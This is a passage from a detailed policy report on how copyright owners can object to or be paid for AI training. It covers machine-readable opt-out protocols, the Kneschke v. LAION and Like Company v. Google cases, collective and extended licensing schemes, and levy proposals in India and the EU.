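Under the TDM Reservation Protocol, a site can set a folder's value to 1 to reserve text and data mining rights in everything under it, whatever the crawler's name, and can add a link to licensing terms. Open Future says the protocol has a clear basis in EU law, but found that its users were mainly news publishers close to its development and that it lets owners specify little detail. For example, an owner who would allow mining for medical research but not for a chatbot can't easily say so.

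Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large number of websites, tried to add such distinctions in September 2025. Its Content Signals are an extra line in robots.txt:

```
User-agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
Allow: /
```

Here the site's owner allows it to appear in search results but refuses its use for training. A third category, ai-input, covers live use such as fetching a page to answer a question. The owner has left this category out and so has expressed no preference about it. In its standard wording, Cloudflare adds that a restriction made this way is a reservation under Article 4.

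The IETF has been working on a common vocabulary that any of these formats could use. In the draft, the robots.txt version looks like this:

```
User-agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

The label train-ai stands for "Foundation Model Production", which means making large general models. In late 2025 the draft's only other term was search, and the working group was not close to agreeing on either. Paul Keller, an editor of the draft and a co-founder of Open Future, attributed the deadlock to deep divisions among the participants and to differences between legal systems, since a preference that has legal force in the EU may have none elsewhere (*LAION Round 2*, Kluwer Copyright Blog, December 2025).

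The wording of an opt-out matters legally, because an organisation that builds a dataset but trains nothing could argue that a refusal of AI training does not apply to it. Really Simple Licensing, a rival format that a group of mostly American publishers released that same month, deals with this by putting the narrower categories inside one that covers all automated processing, which is close to the EU's definition of mining. Keller complains more broadly that software cannot reliably determine what an owner meant when every format has its own terms. Large developers have since begun to agree on something simpler. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) mentions a joint robots.txt signal against training that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect. The signal does not cover live fetching.

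### A photograph on somebody else's site

All four of these signals are tied to a location on the web. Suppose a photographer blocks every training crawler from her portfolio site. A travel magazine buys one of her pictures, and a blogger copies it from the magazine. A crawler then reads the blog's robots.txt, finds no opt-out and saves the photograph. The crawler's operator has kept the robots.txt promise in Measure 1.3, but the photographer's refusal has had no effect.

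The photographer's legal position is less clear. Article 4(3) concerns works whose rightsholders have reserved their use, which suggests that a reservation should apply to every copy of the photograph. But the person who writes the robots.txt file controls a server and may have no rights in anything on it. The photographer could also argue that an unauthorised copy on a blog is not lawfully accessible. That argument is easy to make against a pirate library, but much harder to make against a crawler's operator who could not have known that the blogger lacked permission.

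Rightsholders can instead attach the objection to the work itself. C2PA, a standard for recording where a media file came from, lets a photographer embed a signed statement in an image file that refuses data mining or AI training. The statement stays in the file unless someone removes it, and many websites strip such data when they resize or compress a picture. Open Future considers C2PA useful for files that pass through managed channels but insufficient on its own.

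TDM.ai, a protocol from the company Liccium, avoids that weakness by storing nothing in the file. Software computes a code, the International Standard Content Code, from the picture, and similar pictures produce similar codes. The photographer enters the code and her refusal in a register. A developer computes the code of every image it has collected, looks for matches in the register and deletes any image matched to a refusal. A copy on a stranger's blog produces nearly the same code as the original, so the developer can still match it to the refusal.

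With this method, a crawler has to download a picture to compute its code, so it finds the opt-out only after making a copy. It can check robots.txt before fetching anything. Heavy cropping may prevent a match, and loose matching may flag someone else's similar photograph. Open Future called the approach conceptually strong but immature, and noted that nobody was actively using it yet.

### A register and an accepted list

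Developers need somewhere to look up objections to the use of particular works. Proposals for an EU register tend to assign it to the European Union Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO), which already registers trade marks. A creator would enter a work once, and every developer would check its data against the register. This would help creators who have no website or whose work appears mainly on other people's sites.

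Private registers may not last. The company Spawning ran a Do Not Train registry and promoted a separate file called ai.txt. Open Future reported that by January 2026 neither seemed to be actively maintained and Spawning's tools were no longer publicly available. An artist who registered there may now have an objection that no developer checks. A public body would be less likely to shut down, but it would still have to check who was making each entry, because a false claim could withdraw a work against its owner's wishes. It also probably could not make registration the only way to object, since the Berne Convention forbids countries to make copyright depend on formalities.

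The Commission is trying to settle which opt-out signals count. From 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026 it surveyed rightsholders, developers and others on seven protocols identified in an EUIPO study, including the TDM Reservation Protocol, C2PA, TDM.ai and both of Spawning's tools. It planned to compile a first list and discuss it at two workshops. *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?*, a summary by CEPIC, a trade association for picture agencies, reports strong disagreement in the replies. The Commission had not published a list by October 2026.

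Delay in agreeing a list or a formal standard favours the developers. Until one exists, robots.txt is the only signal that signatories have clearly promised to obey, and it suits a newspaper with its own site far better than a photographer whose pictures are copied to other sites.

### Kneschke v. LAION

The photographer Robert Kneschke brought the case that has tested the opt-out most directly. LAION, the German association behind the dataset LAION-5B, had downloaded one of his pictures from a stock agency's website to check it against its caption. The agency's terms of service and the site's source code contained a sentence in ordinary language barring automated programs from scraping or downloading, according to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*. Kneschke argued that this was a valid reservation of rights.

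The Hamburg regional court dismissed Robert Kneschke's claim against LAION in September 2024, and the higher regional court dismissed his appeal on 10 December 2025 (Technology's Legal Edge, *Robert Kneschke v LAION*, 2025). The appeal judges held that LAION, a non-commercial association that does AI research, could rely on the research exception (Hogan Lovells, *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*). That exception has no opt-out, so Kneschke would have lost even if he had validly reserved his rights.

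The court also considered how Article 4 would have applied, and this part of the ruling has had more influence. The lower court had suggested that plain-language terms might be machine-readable, now that software can interpret ordinary text. Mondaq's *AI and the Redefinition of Law in Code* contrasts the Hamburg approach, which treated a reservation as a declaration to people, with the Amsterdam court's, which treated it as an instruction to software. The appeal judges moved towards the Amsterdam approach. In their view, a reservation is machine-readable only if software can act on it automatically, and they judged the agency's clause by what software could do in 2021, when LAION fetched the picture. LAION had argued that a crawler must be able to find, understand and classify a restriction without risk of error.

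The same sentence might be binding today. Language models read terms of service well, and the companies that sell them will find it awkward to argue otherwise. But reading legal terms on millions of sites takes more work than checking one line of a file, and the terms are often ambiguous. Under the Hamburg test, owners who object in ordinary language can't be sure their objection is valid until a court rules years later.

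The research exception is the larger gap in the opt-out. A research body may lawfully ignore every objection, and it can publish what it builds. LAION's dataset holds no image files, so a company that trains on it must still download the pictures under Article 4, where the opt-out applies. If a research body published the works themselves, the company would never visit the site where the owner had objected, and nothing in its own process would alert it to the objection. It would still need an exception for the copies it made.

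Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing for 3 September 2026, according to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026). In *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, Preiss (2026) reported on 9 September that the judges seemed ready to refer questions about machine-readable opt-outs and the research exception to the EU's Court of Justice. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the decision. A referral would delay the answer for a long time. The Budapest court that referred Like Company v. Google in April 2025 was still waiting for a judgment in early December 2026.

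### Like Company v. Google

Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, sued Google Ireland. It claimed that Google had trained its Gemini models on the company's articles and that the Gemini chatbot had reproduced them in answers between June 2023 and May 2024. It relied on a right that EU law gives press publishers over the online use of their publications. The Court of Justice of the European Union heard argument for six hours, according to the European IP Helpdesk (2026), and Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. An Advocate General proposes an answer, which the judges often follow but don't have to.

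*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) advised the Court not to answer the questions about training, because no evidence showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles and because, in his view, training is not an online use of a press publication. He addressed the subject anyway for completeness, but warned that some of his views on it were provisional. He concluded that training involves copying protected works but that the exception in Article 4 generally permits it (summarised in Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026).

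According to Cornelißen's account, Szpunar placed limits on this. A developer must not collect works from obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries or get round technical protection, and it must respect objections. He accepted robots.txt as a normal way to object, along with Google-Extended, a name that site owners can list in robots.txt to keep pages out of Gemini training without leaving Google's search results. He thought even terms of use might suffice if current crawlers reliably understand them. The Hamburg court was less generous to owners about the software of 2021. Szpunar said owners could use the AI Act's training summary to check whether a developer obeyed, but a small site will probably not be listed there.

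His advice on live answers is stricter. The publisher's right does not cover facts, but a chatbot that retrieves an article may infringe that right if it gets round a paywall or other effective barrier, or if its answer keeps the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original.

### The three-step test

The directive subjects its mining exceptions to the three-step test, the treaty rule that Justice Bansal applied in Delhi. The hardest step for a training exception is that it must not conflict with a work's normal exploitation. Defenders of Article 4 answer that no conflict can arise when owners can withdraw their works at any time. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Training Data, Market Dilution, and the Elephant in the Room* calls this the "opt-out fallacy", because individual authors struggle with the technology and an objection has no effect on works already in training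 sets. Chhabria's idea of market dilution raises another problem, since a novelist who opts out still has to compete with books generated by a model trained on other novelists' work.

The IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don't allow all unlicensed AI* (2025) argues that every copyright exception must pass the three-step test, so developers cannot treat Article 4 as a general permission. It was replying to the copyright scholar Martin Senftleben, who had warned in Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Are the European TDM Exceptions Applicable to GenAI Training?* against using the test to make Article 4 inapplicable indirectly. He argued that if a court finds that generative AI inevitably conflicts with the normal exploitation of works, no exception for training can survive, and the resulting licences will pay only owners of large portfolios and any authors who receive a fair share.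 He would rather see developers pay creators than see courts restore a veto that few creators can use.

Szpunar found that training satisfies all three steps. *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) lists some of his premises. Szpunar accepts that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce its revenue, but says that copyright does not protect anyone against competition as such and that negotiating individual licences would be expensive. It is hard to see how free training could shrink a real licensing market without conflicting with normal exploitation. The best reply is that owners who want to sell licences can opt out, so the ones who lose are those who did not object. That reply is weak for owners who never learned that they could object.

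### Training outside the EU

Copyright is territorial. A developer that downloads and trains in the United States makes its copies there, so an owner who sues over them would normally rely on American law, under which the European reservation is only a request. Getty's British claim about Stable Diffusion failed for a similar reason. The opt-out would therefore mainly bind companies that train in Europe.

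The AI Act tries to close this gap by regulating the sale of models in the EU. Under its preamble, any provider placing a general-purpose model on the EU market should comply with the copyright duties wherever the training took place, so that nobody gains an advantage from lower standards abroad. But a preamble guides interpretation without creating duties, and Article 53 requires only a policy for complying with EU copyright law. If that law does not reach copying in Texas, a provider can argue that its policy need not either. Copyright owners have a stronger argument from the duty to identify and obey reservations, which the article states expressly and without a geographical limit. However, only the Commission can enforce that duty against a provider, and a photographer cannot use it to claim a licence fee.

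Szpunar discusses whether EU copyright law can protect owners against training abroad. The Court can decide Like Company's case without answering that question, particularly if it follows his advice on the hypothetical questions. For now, an EU opt-out has the most force against signatories of the Code, which have promised to obey robots.txt.

### The bargaining position of an owner who objects

Szpunar believes that publishers who can block chatbots have a strong bargaining position, because a chatbot needs press articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel, who writes on competition law, disagrees. He points out that each side's bargaining position depends on what it can do without a deal. By Szpunar's own account, Google uses the same crawlers for search and its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may disappear from the search results that bring its readers, whereas the chatbot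 can use another publisher's articles. Schrepel adds that Szpunar's opinion cites none of the five competition authorities that have examined the market between publishers and AI companies since 2020.

His criticism concerns live answers and applies less to training. Google-Extended lets a publisher refuse training without losing its place in search, and blocking GPTBot doesn't affect search at all, so a publisher loses almost nothing by refusing. But a developer also loses little by going without one newspaper among thousands, so most owners won't find a buyer for the rights the opt-out lets them sell.

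## The case for collective licences that creators can refuse

A developer can easily do without one newspaper, but would struggle to replace every newspaper in a country. Collecting societies want to license works on that larger scale. One contract covering thousands of owners would let the developer negotiate once, and would give the owner of a small archive some of the bargaining power that a large publisher has alone. Owners who dislike the terms can keep their works out of the licence.

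Many creators seem to want a collective licence they can refuse. The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), which collects money for British writers, surveyed authors about AI and found that roughly 81 per cent would welcome a collective licence and 72 per cent would prefer to keep a right to opt out (Publishers Weekly, *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey*). The Design and Artists Copyright Society (DACS) put a similar question to 1,000 visual artists. Its head of policy, Reema Selhi, told a House of Lords committee that 84 per cent said they would license their work if they were paid (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). Both societies hope to sell such licences, and their surveys don't show how many creators would still agree at the price a society could actually get.

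The societies also have long experience of this kind of work. In 2024-25 those in the UK represented more than 600,000 rightsholders and paid them over £2.5 billion, according to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* of March 2026. That record counters the argument that nobody could clear rights in so many works. It doesn't counter the argument that training takes nothing an owner is entitled to sell, which the societies reject. Five Nordic music societies hold that building or selling any AI model involves acts that "require licensing agreements with rightsholders" (STIM's *Position on licensing of generative AI*). They want a licence at each of three stages: training, running an AI service and using its output (Teosto's *Nordic Music CMOs Present Joint Principles for Licensing AI* (2025)). In a country whose courts rule that training needs no licence, they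 could not sell one for the first stage.

### From mandate to payment

A voluntary licence starts with a mandate, the rightsholder's authority for the society to license a particular use. In March 2026 Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS), a British non-profit owned by publishers' trade associations, began asking publishers for mandates. It runs the scheme with ALCS and the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA), which already sells licences to copy from books and magazines. Wiggin's *AI and Publishing* explains that each publisher chooses which works to offer and for which of three purposes: training, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model, usually on specialist material) and retrieval for live answers. Publishers outside PLS can also join.

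The publisher then supplies the works, because CLA has built a store of files for AI companies to use. Collecting societies do not usually provide the works they license. A radio station that buys a music licence, for example, already has the records. Selhi told the Lords committee that many reported AI deals are sales of content, such as clean images with good descriptions, and do not license copyright. The British scheme sells content and permission together, so a developer that thinks it needs no permission might still find the content worth buying.

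Next, the society sets a tariff. GEMA, the German society that won the case over song lyrics, proposed in September 2024 that companies offering music generators pay 30 per cent of their net revenue, plus a share of what the generated music later earns. A company with €2 million in net revenue would owe €600,000 for the first part, and a startup with no sales would owe little. With a share of revenue, neither side has to value each song. This suits a product made almost entirely from one society's repertoire, but a general chatbot is trained on novels, news, code and lyrics. If the societies for all four asked for 30 per cent, the company would owe 120 per cent of its net revenue.

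The licensee also has to report what it used. Radio stations can send in playlists, and a developer could send a list of the works in its dataset. Selhi's society wants ten kinds of information, including the web address of each image. It needs the address because the same painting may appear on a book cover, in a museum's photograph and on a pirate site, and different people may hold rights in each. DACS and PICSEL, another society for visual artists, have stayed out of the British licence because they can't yet tell which images it would cover. The licence therefore covers only text and excludes the freelance illustrator in the earlier example.

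Developers told the committee that collecting every address would cost too much. Ed Newton-Rex, a former Stability AI employee who runs the campaign group Fairly Trained, replied that developers already have the addresses, because a company that will train another model next year keeps a record of where its data came from. He seems right about data that a company collected itself, but records are less likely to survive for text that came through two or three merged collections.

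The last step is distribution, in which CLA passes the money to the four bodies that own it, which represent authors, publishers and visual artists, and they pay individuals. A music society can divide a radio station's fee by counting plays, but there is no similar count for training texts. STIM, the Swedish music society, has hired a company called Sureel, whose software is meant to trace each piece of generated music back to the human works that influenced it. *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence*, published by CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, says this makes revenue auditable in real time. An auditor could check that STIM had paid out what Sureel's software calculated, but checking the calculation itself would be harder, because every song in the training data adjusted the same weights.

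### Who has signed

CLA first promised its generative AI licence for the third quarter of 2025. In December 2025 its general counsel, Serena Dederding, still expected to launch it in the coming year. PLS opened the scheme to publishers in March 2026, when CLA was only in early talks with AI companies (Tobitt (2026), in *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms*). More than 250 publishers have opted in since then, according to Books+Publishing's *More than 250 UK publishers opt in to collective AI licensing scheme*, though PLS alone represents over 4,500.

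CLA's *AI Training Licensing for Businesses* now offers developers text for training, fine-tuning and retrieval, with an indemnity if a third party sues them for infringement. It gives no price and invites companies to enquire. No AI developer has publicly signed a licence. PLS's *IPG Autumn Conference 2026* (2026) still described collective licensing as "a possible route" for publishers.

On 9 September 2025, STIM announced a licence agreement with Songfox, a Stockholm startup whose customers use AI to make covers and new songs. Desmarais (2025) reported that STIM had signed for its 100,000 artists, but, as RouteNote points out, the licence covers only those who have explicitly agreed to it. STIM called the launch a test with "a deliberately limited repertoire" (Music Business Worldwide's *Sweden’s STIM has launched the world’s first AI license*). CDO Magazine reports that Songfox pays a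 mixture of licence fees and shares of revenue. A deal with one startup for a small catalogue can show that the licensing paperwork works, but not what a large developer would pay.

GEMA has put more effort into litigation. Lewis Silkin's *Copyright owners v AI developers* (2026) says that GEMA brought the lyrics case as a test case to start licensing negotiations, which suggests that publishing a tariff had not been enough to interest OpenAI.

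The Copyright Clearance Center, an American licensing body, sells a different kind of collective licence, which covers the internal use of copyrighted material in AI systems (Publishers Weekly's *PW Digital Marketplace*). A drug company could use it to put journal articles into its own AI tool, but a developer could not use it to train a public chatbot. In June 2026 CLA and its Australian counterpart, the Copyright Agency (2026), agreed to license each other's works for use in prompts that staff type into AI tools at work, but the Australian society was still consulting its members about model development. Societies have moved faster on licences for businesses that use AI, many of which already buy copying licences from them, than on licences for companies that build it.

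As of March 2026, the UK government knew of only one body offering a collective licence for training generative models in Britain. That body, Merlin, licenses music for independent record labels and had made agreements with the AI audio companies ElevenLabs and Udio.

Newton-Rex blames the shortage of buyers on unwillingness to pay. He told the Lords committee that investors had refused to fund companies because those companies paid for training data and their competitors did not. DACS contacted nearly every company that makes image generators, and many preferred to wait for the government to decide on copyright. West, chief executive of PLS, thinks demand will come as publishers close off their websites, lawsuits multiply and machine-written text fills the web.

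Two of the largest possible customers sound unenthusiastic. Anthropic told the British government that collective licences could lower transaction costs but would raise many practical problems. Meta said that pressure to buy them would make Britain "highly unattractive for AI developers". The Getty ruling further weakens the societies' position, because a developer that trains abroad may not need a British training licence.

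### Licences that cover non-members

A British collecting society that wants to extend a collective licence to people who never joined must show that it significantly represents the rightsholders the licence would affect, and apply to a minister for approval. Non-members can still withdraw their works. No such scheme is running in the UK.

Article 12 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets member states set up the same arrangement where asking each owner would be "typically onerous and impractical". The society must treat members and non-members equally and publicise the licence before anyone uses the works, but it doesn't have to write to each owner. The main benefit for a company using the works is that an extended licence also covers non-members, so it needs to remove only the works of those who object. Under a voluntary licence, the company still risks a lawsuit from any author who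 never joined, and CLA's indemnity is one way to cover that risk.

Denmark was the first to use an extended licence for AI. On 8 December 2025 its culture ministry approved one for Tekst & Node, a society for written works. The licence covers only literary works in AI tools for internal use, such as one a primary school uses in teaching or a company runs for its staff (Foged, 2026, *First extended collective licence approval for text and data mining*). OpenAI could not use it to train a model for the public. Tekst & Node sells these rights as supplements to its existing agreements with schools and workplaces.

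The approval adds a second chance to object, after the one in Article 4. Suppose a Danish publisher reserves the rights in a translated novel, as the publishers' association Danske Forlag recommends. A company then needs a licence to mine the book. If the translator has never heard of Tekst & Node and does nothing, a company with the society's licence can use the translation in its internal tool, on fixed terms and for a fee that the translator is entitled to share. The translator can withdraw from the licence, and the company would then have to negotiate for the translation separately.

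Foged stresses that the law treats an owner's silence differently at the two stages. An owner who fails to reserve rights under Article 4 gets no payment and no report of the use, while one who reserves them but then overlooks the licence is still covered by its terms and gets paid.

However, a member state can't extend a licence over uses that EU law already allows for free. As Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* explains, a national scheme for text and data mining can operate only where the owner has validly reserved the right. Extended licences are meant to include authors who do nothing, but under this one an author is paid for uses within the mining exception only if somebody, usually the publisher, has first reserved the right. Where it is unclear whether a reservation is valid, it is also unclear whether the licence covers those uses.

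In November 2024 Spain's government published a more ambitious plan, a draft decree for extended licences that would cover the training of generative models. It dropped the draft two months later after authors' organisations protested. The draft would have given developers ten working days to stop using the works of anyone who withdrew from the licence, but it left unclear what that meant for models already on the market. In practice, withdrawal would have protected works only from use in future models, as an ordinary opt-out does, so it matters a great deal how early the collecting society tells creators about the licence.

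The scheme would also have applied only in Spain, because a national extension has effect only in the country that grants it. A developer serving all of Europe would have to get approval in each country or persuade the EU to create a single approval. Developers that already hold direct licences could also pay twice for the same works.

### Offers that software can read

Publishers who don't want to wait for a collecting society can offer licences on their own websites. With Really Simple Licensing (RSL), they add a line to robots.txt that points to a file of terms. In that file they can allow some uses, refuse others and ask for something in return, such as a fee for each page fetched, a fee each time a page contributes to an answer, or just credit. Developers can then see how to get permission, which a refusal in robots.txt alone doesn't explain, and both sides can skip the first round of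 emails.

In July 2025 Cloudflare announced pay per crawl, which lets website owners charge crawlers for access to their pages. When a crawler requests a page, Cloudflare's server can respond with a price and the rarely used error code 402, "Payment Required". If the crawler repeats the request with a line accepting the price, the server sends the page. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it to the site. The owner sets one price for the whole site and decides for each crawler whether to charge it, admit it free or block it. Crawlers can ignore robots.txt, but Cloudflare can enforce the owner's choice on any crawler it recognises.

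Both tools pay whoever runs the website, which may not be the person who made the work. A fee per fetch is also a crude way to charge for training, since a developer can fetch a page once and train ten models on it. The owner also needs a buyer who can't get the same page free elsewhere, perhaps from an archive such as Common Crawl's.

RSL's founders also set up a collective, now called the Internet Licensing Collective. Yahoo became its first customer in November 2026, signing a licence for its AI search engine, Scout (Guaglione (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). Yahoo pays a blanket fee tied to revenue, and neither side has published the amount. Doug Leeds, a co-founder, said that the percentage rises with the licensee's revenue so that small companies can afford to enter. The collective divides the money according to how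 much of a publisher's content Scout uses and whether the answer credits the publisher. Content used only to check a fact may earn less (Deck (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*).

Yahoo is an encouraging first customer but an unusual one, because it is a large publisher and was an early supporter of RSL. The deal also concerns live answers, where the search engine can log every page it opens. A collective that licensed training would have no such log to use when dividing the money.

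### Who speaks for the creator

Membership is the weak point of any voluntary scheme. Wolters Kluwer points out that such a scheme can cover only people who know about it and choose to join, and that small and independent creators, who have most to fear from AI, often lack the time or knowledge. If a society's repertoire has gaps, it can't offer a developer full legal safety, and the developer can buy licences from a few big publishers instead. Dederding replies that the British licence exists for authors and publishers who can't negotiate alone, and that it works alongside direct deals. It was designed that way, but only 250 publishers have joined so far, which suggests that many of those it was meant for have not taken it up, or are waiting to see whether anybody buys.

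Letting the largest owners deal directly can also weaken a collective licence. The BPI, which represents the British record industry, told the government that collective licences for sound recordings earn only a fraction of what direct deals do. If the owners of the most valuable works stay out for that reason, the society has less to offer and the members who need it most get a worse price.

Creators who join a society don't thereby settle whether it may license their work for AI training. Many members signed their contracts long before generative models existed, and a society or publisher might read a general clause in an old agreement as consent. The Council of Music Makers, a British group of musicians' organisations, wants consent that is "explicit, specific and meaningful". STIM and the British scheme meet part of that demand by asking for a new mandate. But in the British scheme PLS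 asks publishers, so an author whose contract lets the publisher decide may never be asked. Selhi responds to such worries by saying that members govern their societies and can decide how they run. That response would be more convincing if members voted on AI licensing.

A society can also use its authority to refuse. Koda, the Danish music society, has advised its members to reserve their rights against data mining. If most of them do so, developers lose the free exception for Danish music and have a much stronger reason to negotiate than one songwriter's reservation would give them.

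Extension solves the membership problem by covering creators who have said nothing, many of whom won't know they are covered. In the ALCS survey, 77 per cent of authors did not know whether anyone had used their work to train AI. When Newton-Rex ran an opt-out scheme at an AI company, fewer than 10 per cent of those eligible opted out. He thinks many missed the email or did not understand it. The silence of those who did not opt out should not count as agreement, whether or not a scheme pays.

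Defenders of extended licences can reply that owners rarely have a real choice without them. Where the law treats silence as permission for free use, an extended licence at least adds a fee and a second chance to opt out. This is a good argument in the EU, as long as the comparison is with Article 4. It is weaker in a country that requires permission by default, because there an extended licence removes a protection that owners have even if they say nothing.

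### Who checks the price

Critics say collecting societies have both too little power over AI companies and too much, and each complaint fits a different legal situation. When developers can train for free, a society has little to bargain with, and Wolters Kluwer expects it to do badly against companies that can deal directly with the big content owners. If the law requires permission and one society holds nearly all of a country's music, the developer must accept its price or do without the music. An extended licence makes the second situation more likely because it makes the society's repertoire complete.

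European courts have dealt with such complaints before. *ECL as a solution for training of AI* (2024), a seminar presentation about Swedish practice, says that Swedish societies have been accused of abusing their strong position. In one case, the broadcasters Kanal 5 and TV4 objected to STIM charging them a share of their revenue. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2008 that a dominant society may do this if the charge is broadly in proportion to how much of its music the broadcaster uses, unless a more precise way of measuring that use exists that would not cost disproportionately more. The same test could apply to GEMA's 30 per cent. A company whose generator learned mostly from music outside GEMA's repertoire could object that the charge ignores how little of GEMA's music it used, and a society that relies on software such as Sureel's would find it hard to deny that a more precise method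 exists.

British licensees can take disputes to the Copyright Tribunal, and American courts have supervised the two biggest performing rights societies since the 1940s. A 2014 EU directive requires collecting societies to negotiate in good faith and to set tariffs that are reasonable in relation to the economic value of the use.

Viveca Still, a Finnish legal adviser and editor, asked in *Licensing works for AI* (September 2026) whether Nordic societies comply with that directive when they extend their AI licences to uses that copyright exceptions already permit. Still accepts that the scope of the mining exceptions is uncertain for generative models, and that anyone who puts protected material into an AI tool's output needs permission. But a society that charges for a use that an exception clearly covers is selling permission the customer doesn't need.

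While the courts disagree, the societies have a fair defence for charging for training on their whole repertoire. The Munich court held that the exception did not cover lyrics that a model had memorised, and a customer may reasonably pay to be safe from a similar claim. That defence would weaken if the Court of Justice followed Szpunar. A society could still charge for works whose owners have reserved their rights and for output that repeats protected text, but it would struggle to justify a training tariff based on its whole repertoire.

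## The case for compulsory licences and levies

Most copyright owners have not yet found a buyer through either opt-outs or voluntary collective licences. Supporters of compulsory licences and levies conclude that lawmakers should stop waiting for owners and developers to agree. Developers could then train on published works without permission, but would have to pay.

Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) argues that even a licensing market that works well can't reach most of the content that models learn from, because the largest developers sign deals with the largest rightsholders. An illustrator with forty drawings online gets no offer, and a small developer can't afford the archives its rivals buy.

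Pooling owners' rights doesn't solve this, because a contract binds only those who sign it. Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* describes a Dutch language model whose makers use only licensed material and share money with the owners, an arrangement the article calls a levy reinvented by contract. The large commercial developers would not join such an arrangement voluntarily, and it would need their revenue to be worth running.

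Under a legal duty to pay, owners would also not have to prove that a developer used a particular work or find a court whose law covers the training, both of which have defeated claimants. A duty that attaches to sales would apply wherever the developer trained, and nobody would have to trace a work to collect payment.

Some advocates add that AI companies need new human work. *Wege zur KI-Grundvergütung*, a German law article on a basic payment for AI use, argues that models get worse if they keep recombining the same repertoire, and can't reflect new events or new forms of expression without fresh material. Farchy and Blain (2025), in a French report on paying for cultural content, also discuss the degeneration of models trained on synthetic data. Even if they are right, any one company might not pay for new work, since its competitors would benefit just as much. That is a reason to make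 payment compulsory for all of them.

### How the schemes calculate payment

All the schemes use some version of the same calculation:

```
fund = rate × revenue base
share of a class = fund × percentage set for that class
```

The revenue a levy applies to can matter as much as its rate. Suppose a company earns €100 million in the EU from selling access to its model and €200 million from an office program with the model built in. A 2 per cent levy on all of this revenue raises €6 million. A 2 per cent levy on model access alone raises €2 million, and the rate would have to be 6 per cent to raise as much.

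Four proposals differ mainly in what the payment is calculated on, who receives it and what happens to a rights owner who refuses. One appears in *Key Issues* (2026) by Creative Commons, the nonprofit that writes the standard licences for sharing work freely.

| Proposal | What triggers payment | Revenue base | Who receives the money | Can an owner refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, December 2025 | Commercial launch of an AI system | The developer's revenue | Rightsholders who register their works | No |
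| Creative Commons, October 2026 | Not specified | Not specified | A fund for open information | Yes, through a register of opt-outs |
| Open Future, November 2026 | Sale of model access in the EU | EU revenue from model access | Creators and rightsholders; libraries, open projects and public media | Only by restricting access to the work |
| Germany, November 2026 | Generating content in the EU | Not public | Rightsholders who allow free training | Yes, but they lose the collective payment |

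The Indian committee left the rate to be set later and Open Future announced its plan without a figure, so nobody can say yet how much either proposal would raise.

### India's mandatory licence

In April 2025 India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), which oversees the copyright office, appointed a committee on generative AI and copyright. According to DPIIT's *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), most technology companies told the committee they wanted a copyright exception that would make training free, and a few would have accepted one with an opt-out. The content industry unanimously wanted voluntary licensing.

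The committee proposed a single mandatory licence covering AI training on all lawfully accessed works, with no opt-out. Neither side had asked for this. Open Future's *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025) called the proposal probably the most comprehensive attempt by any government to set up payment for the use of copyright works in AI.

Under India's draft policy, a startup in Bengaluru could copy any book or article it had lawful access to, and would owe no royalties until it launched its model commercially (Free Press Journal, *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid Licensing Model*, 2025). A government-appointed committee would set the rate, subject to court review (Storyboard18, *DPIIT extends consultation on generative AI–copyright framework till February 6*, 2026). The startup would pay a new central body, CRCAT, which would pass the money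 to rightsholders through their collecting societies.

The plan has two advantages over an opt-out. First, according to BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India*, the royalties would be retrospective, so companies already selling models would pay for past training, which an opt-out cannot cover. Second, linking the royalty to revenue serves one of the plan's stated aims, levelling the playing field for startups (Reddy, 2026, *Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)*).

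The registration rule is a weakness because a blogger who never registers would supply training material like everyone else but receive no royalties. Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons* makes a different objection, that the scheme pays only registered rightsholders and doesn't recognise the freely shared knowledge, such as Wikipedia, that models also learn from.

Indian critics also pointed out that the government had changed its position. According to *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments*, the commerce ministry held in February 2024 that existing law was adequate and that developers needed permission for commercial uses beyond fair dealing. By December 2025 one of the ministry's departments considered the law insufficient.

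DPIIT extended its consultation to 6 February 2026. It intended to publish a second paper, on whether AI-generated works can have copyright, before any amendment to the Copyright Act of 1957. In May, Scaria (2026) was still analysing the plan as a committee's proposal in *An AI Tax in the Name of Copyright?*. Justice Bansal applied the existing statute when he decided ANI's application in July.

His ruling changes what the plan would do for rightsholders. In December 2025 they could plausibly argue that it took away a right to refuse. If training counts as fair dealing, they have no such right, and the mandatory licence would bring them money they can't otherwise claim. Developers now have less reason to accept it, since they would be paying for something the court has provisionally let them do for free. ANI's appeal could reverse both positions.

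### A share of model revenue in Europe

Open Future's proposal of 10 November 2026 would require companies that commercially supply access to a model in the EU to pay a percentage of their EU revenue from that access into a single European fund, if the model was trained on publicly available content. This would apply wherever the company is based or trained the model. In exchange, owners could no longer reserve such content under Article 4, so an opt-out in robots.txt would no longer have legal effect against training.

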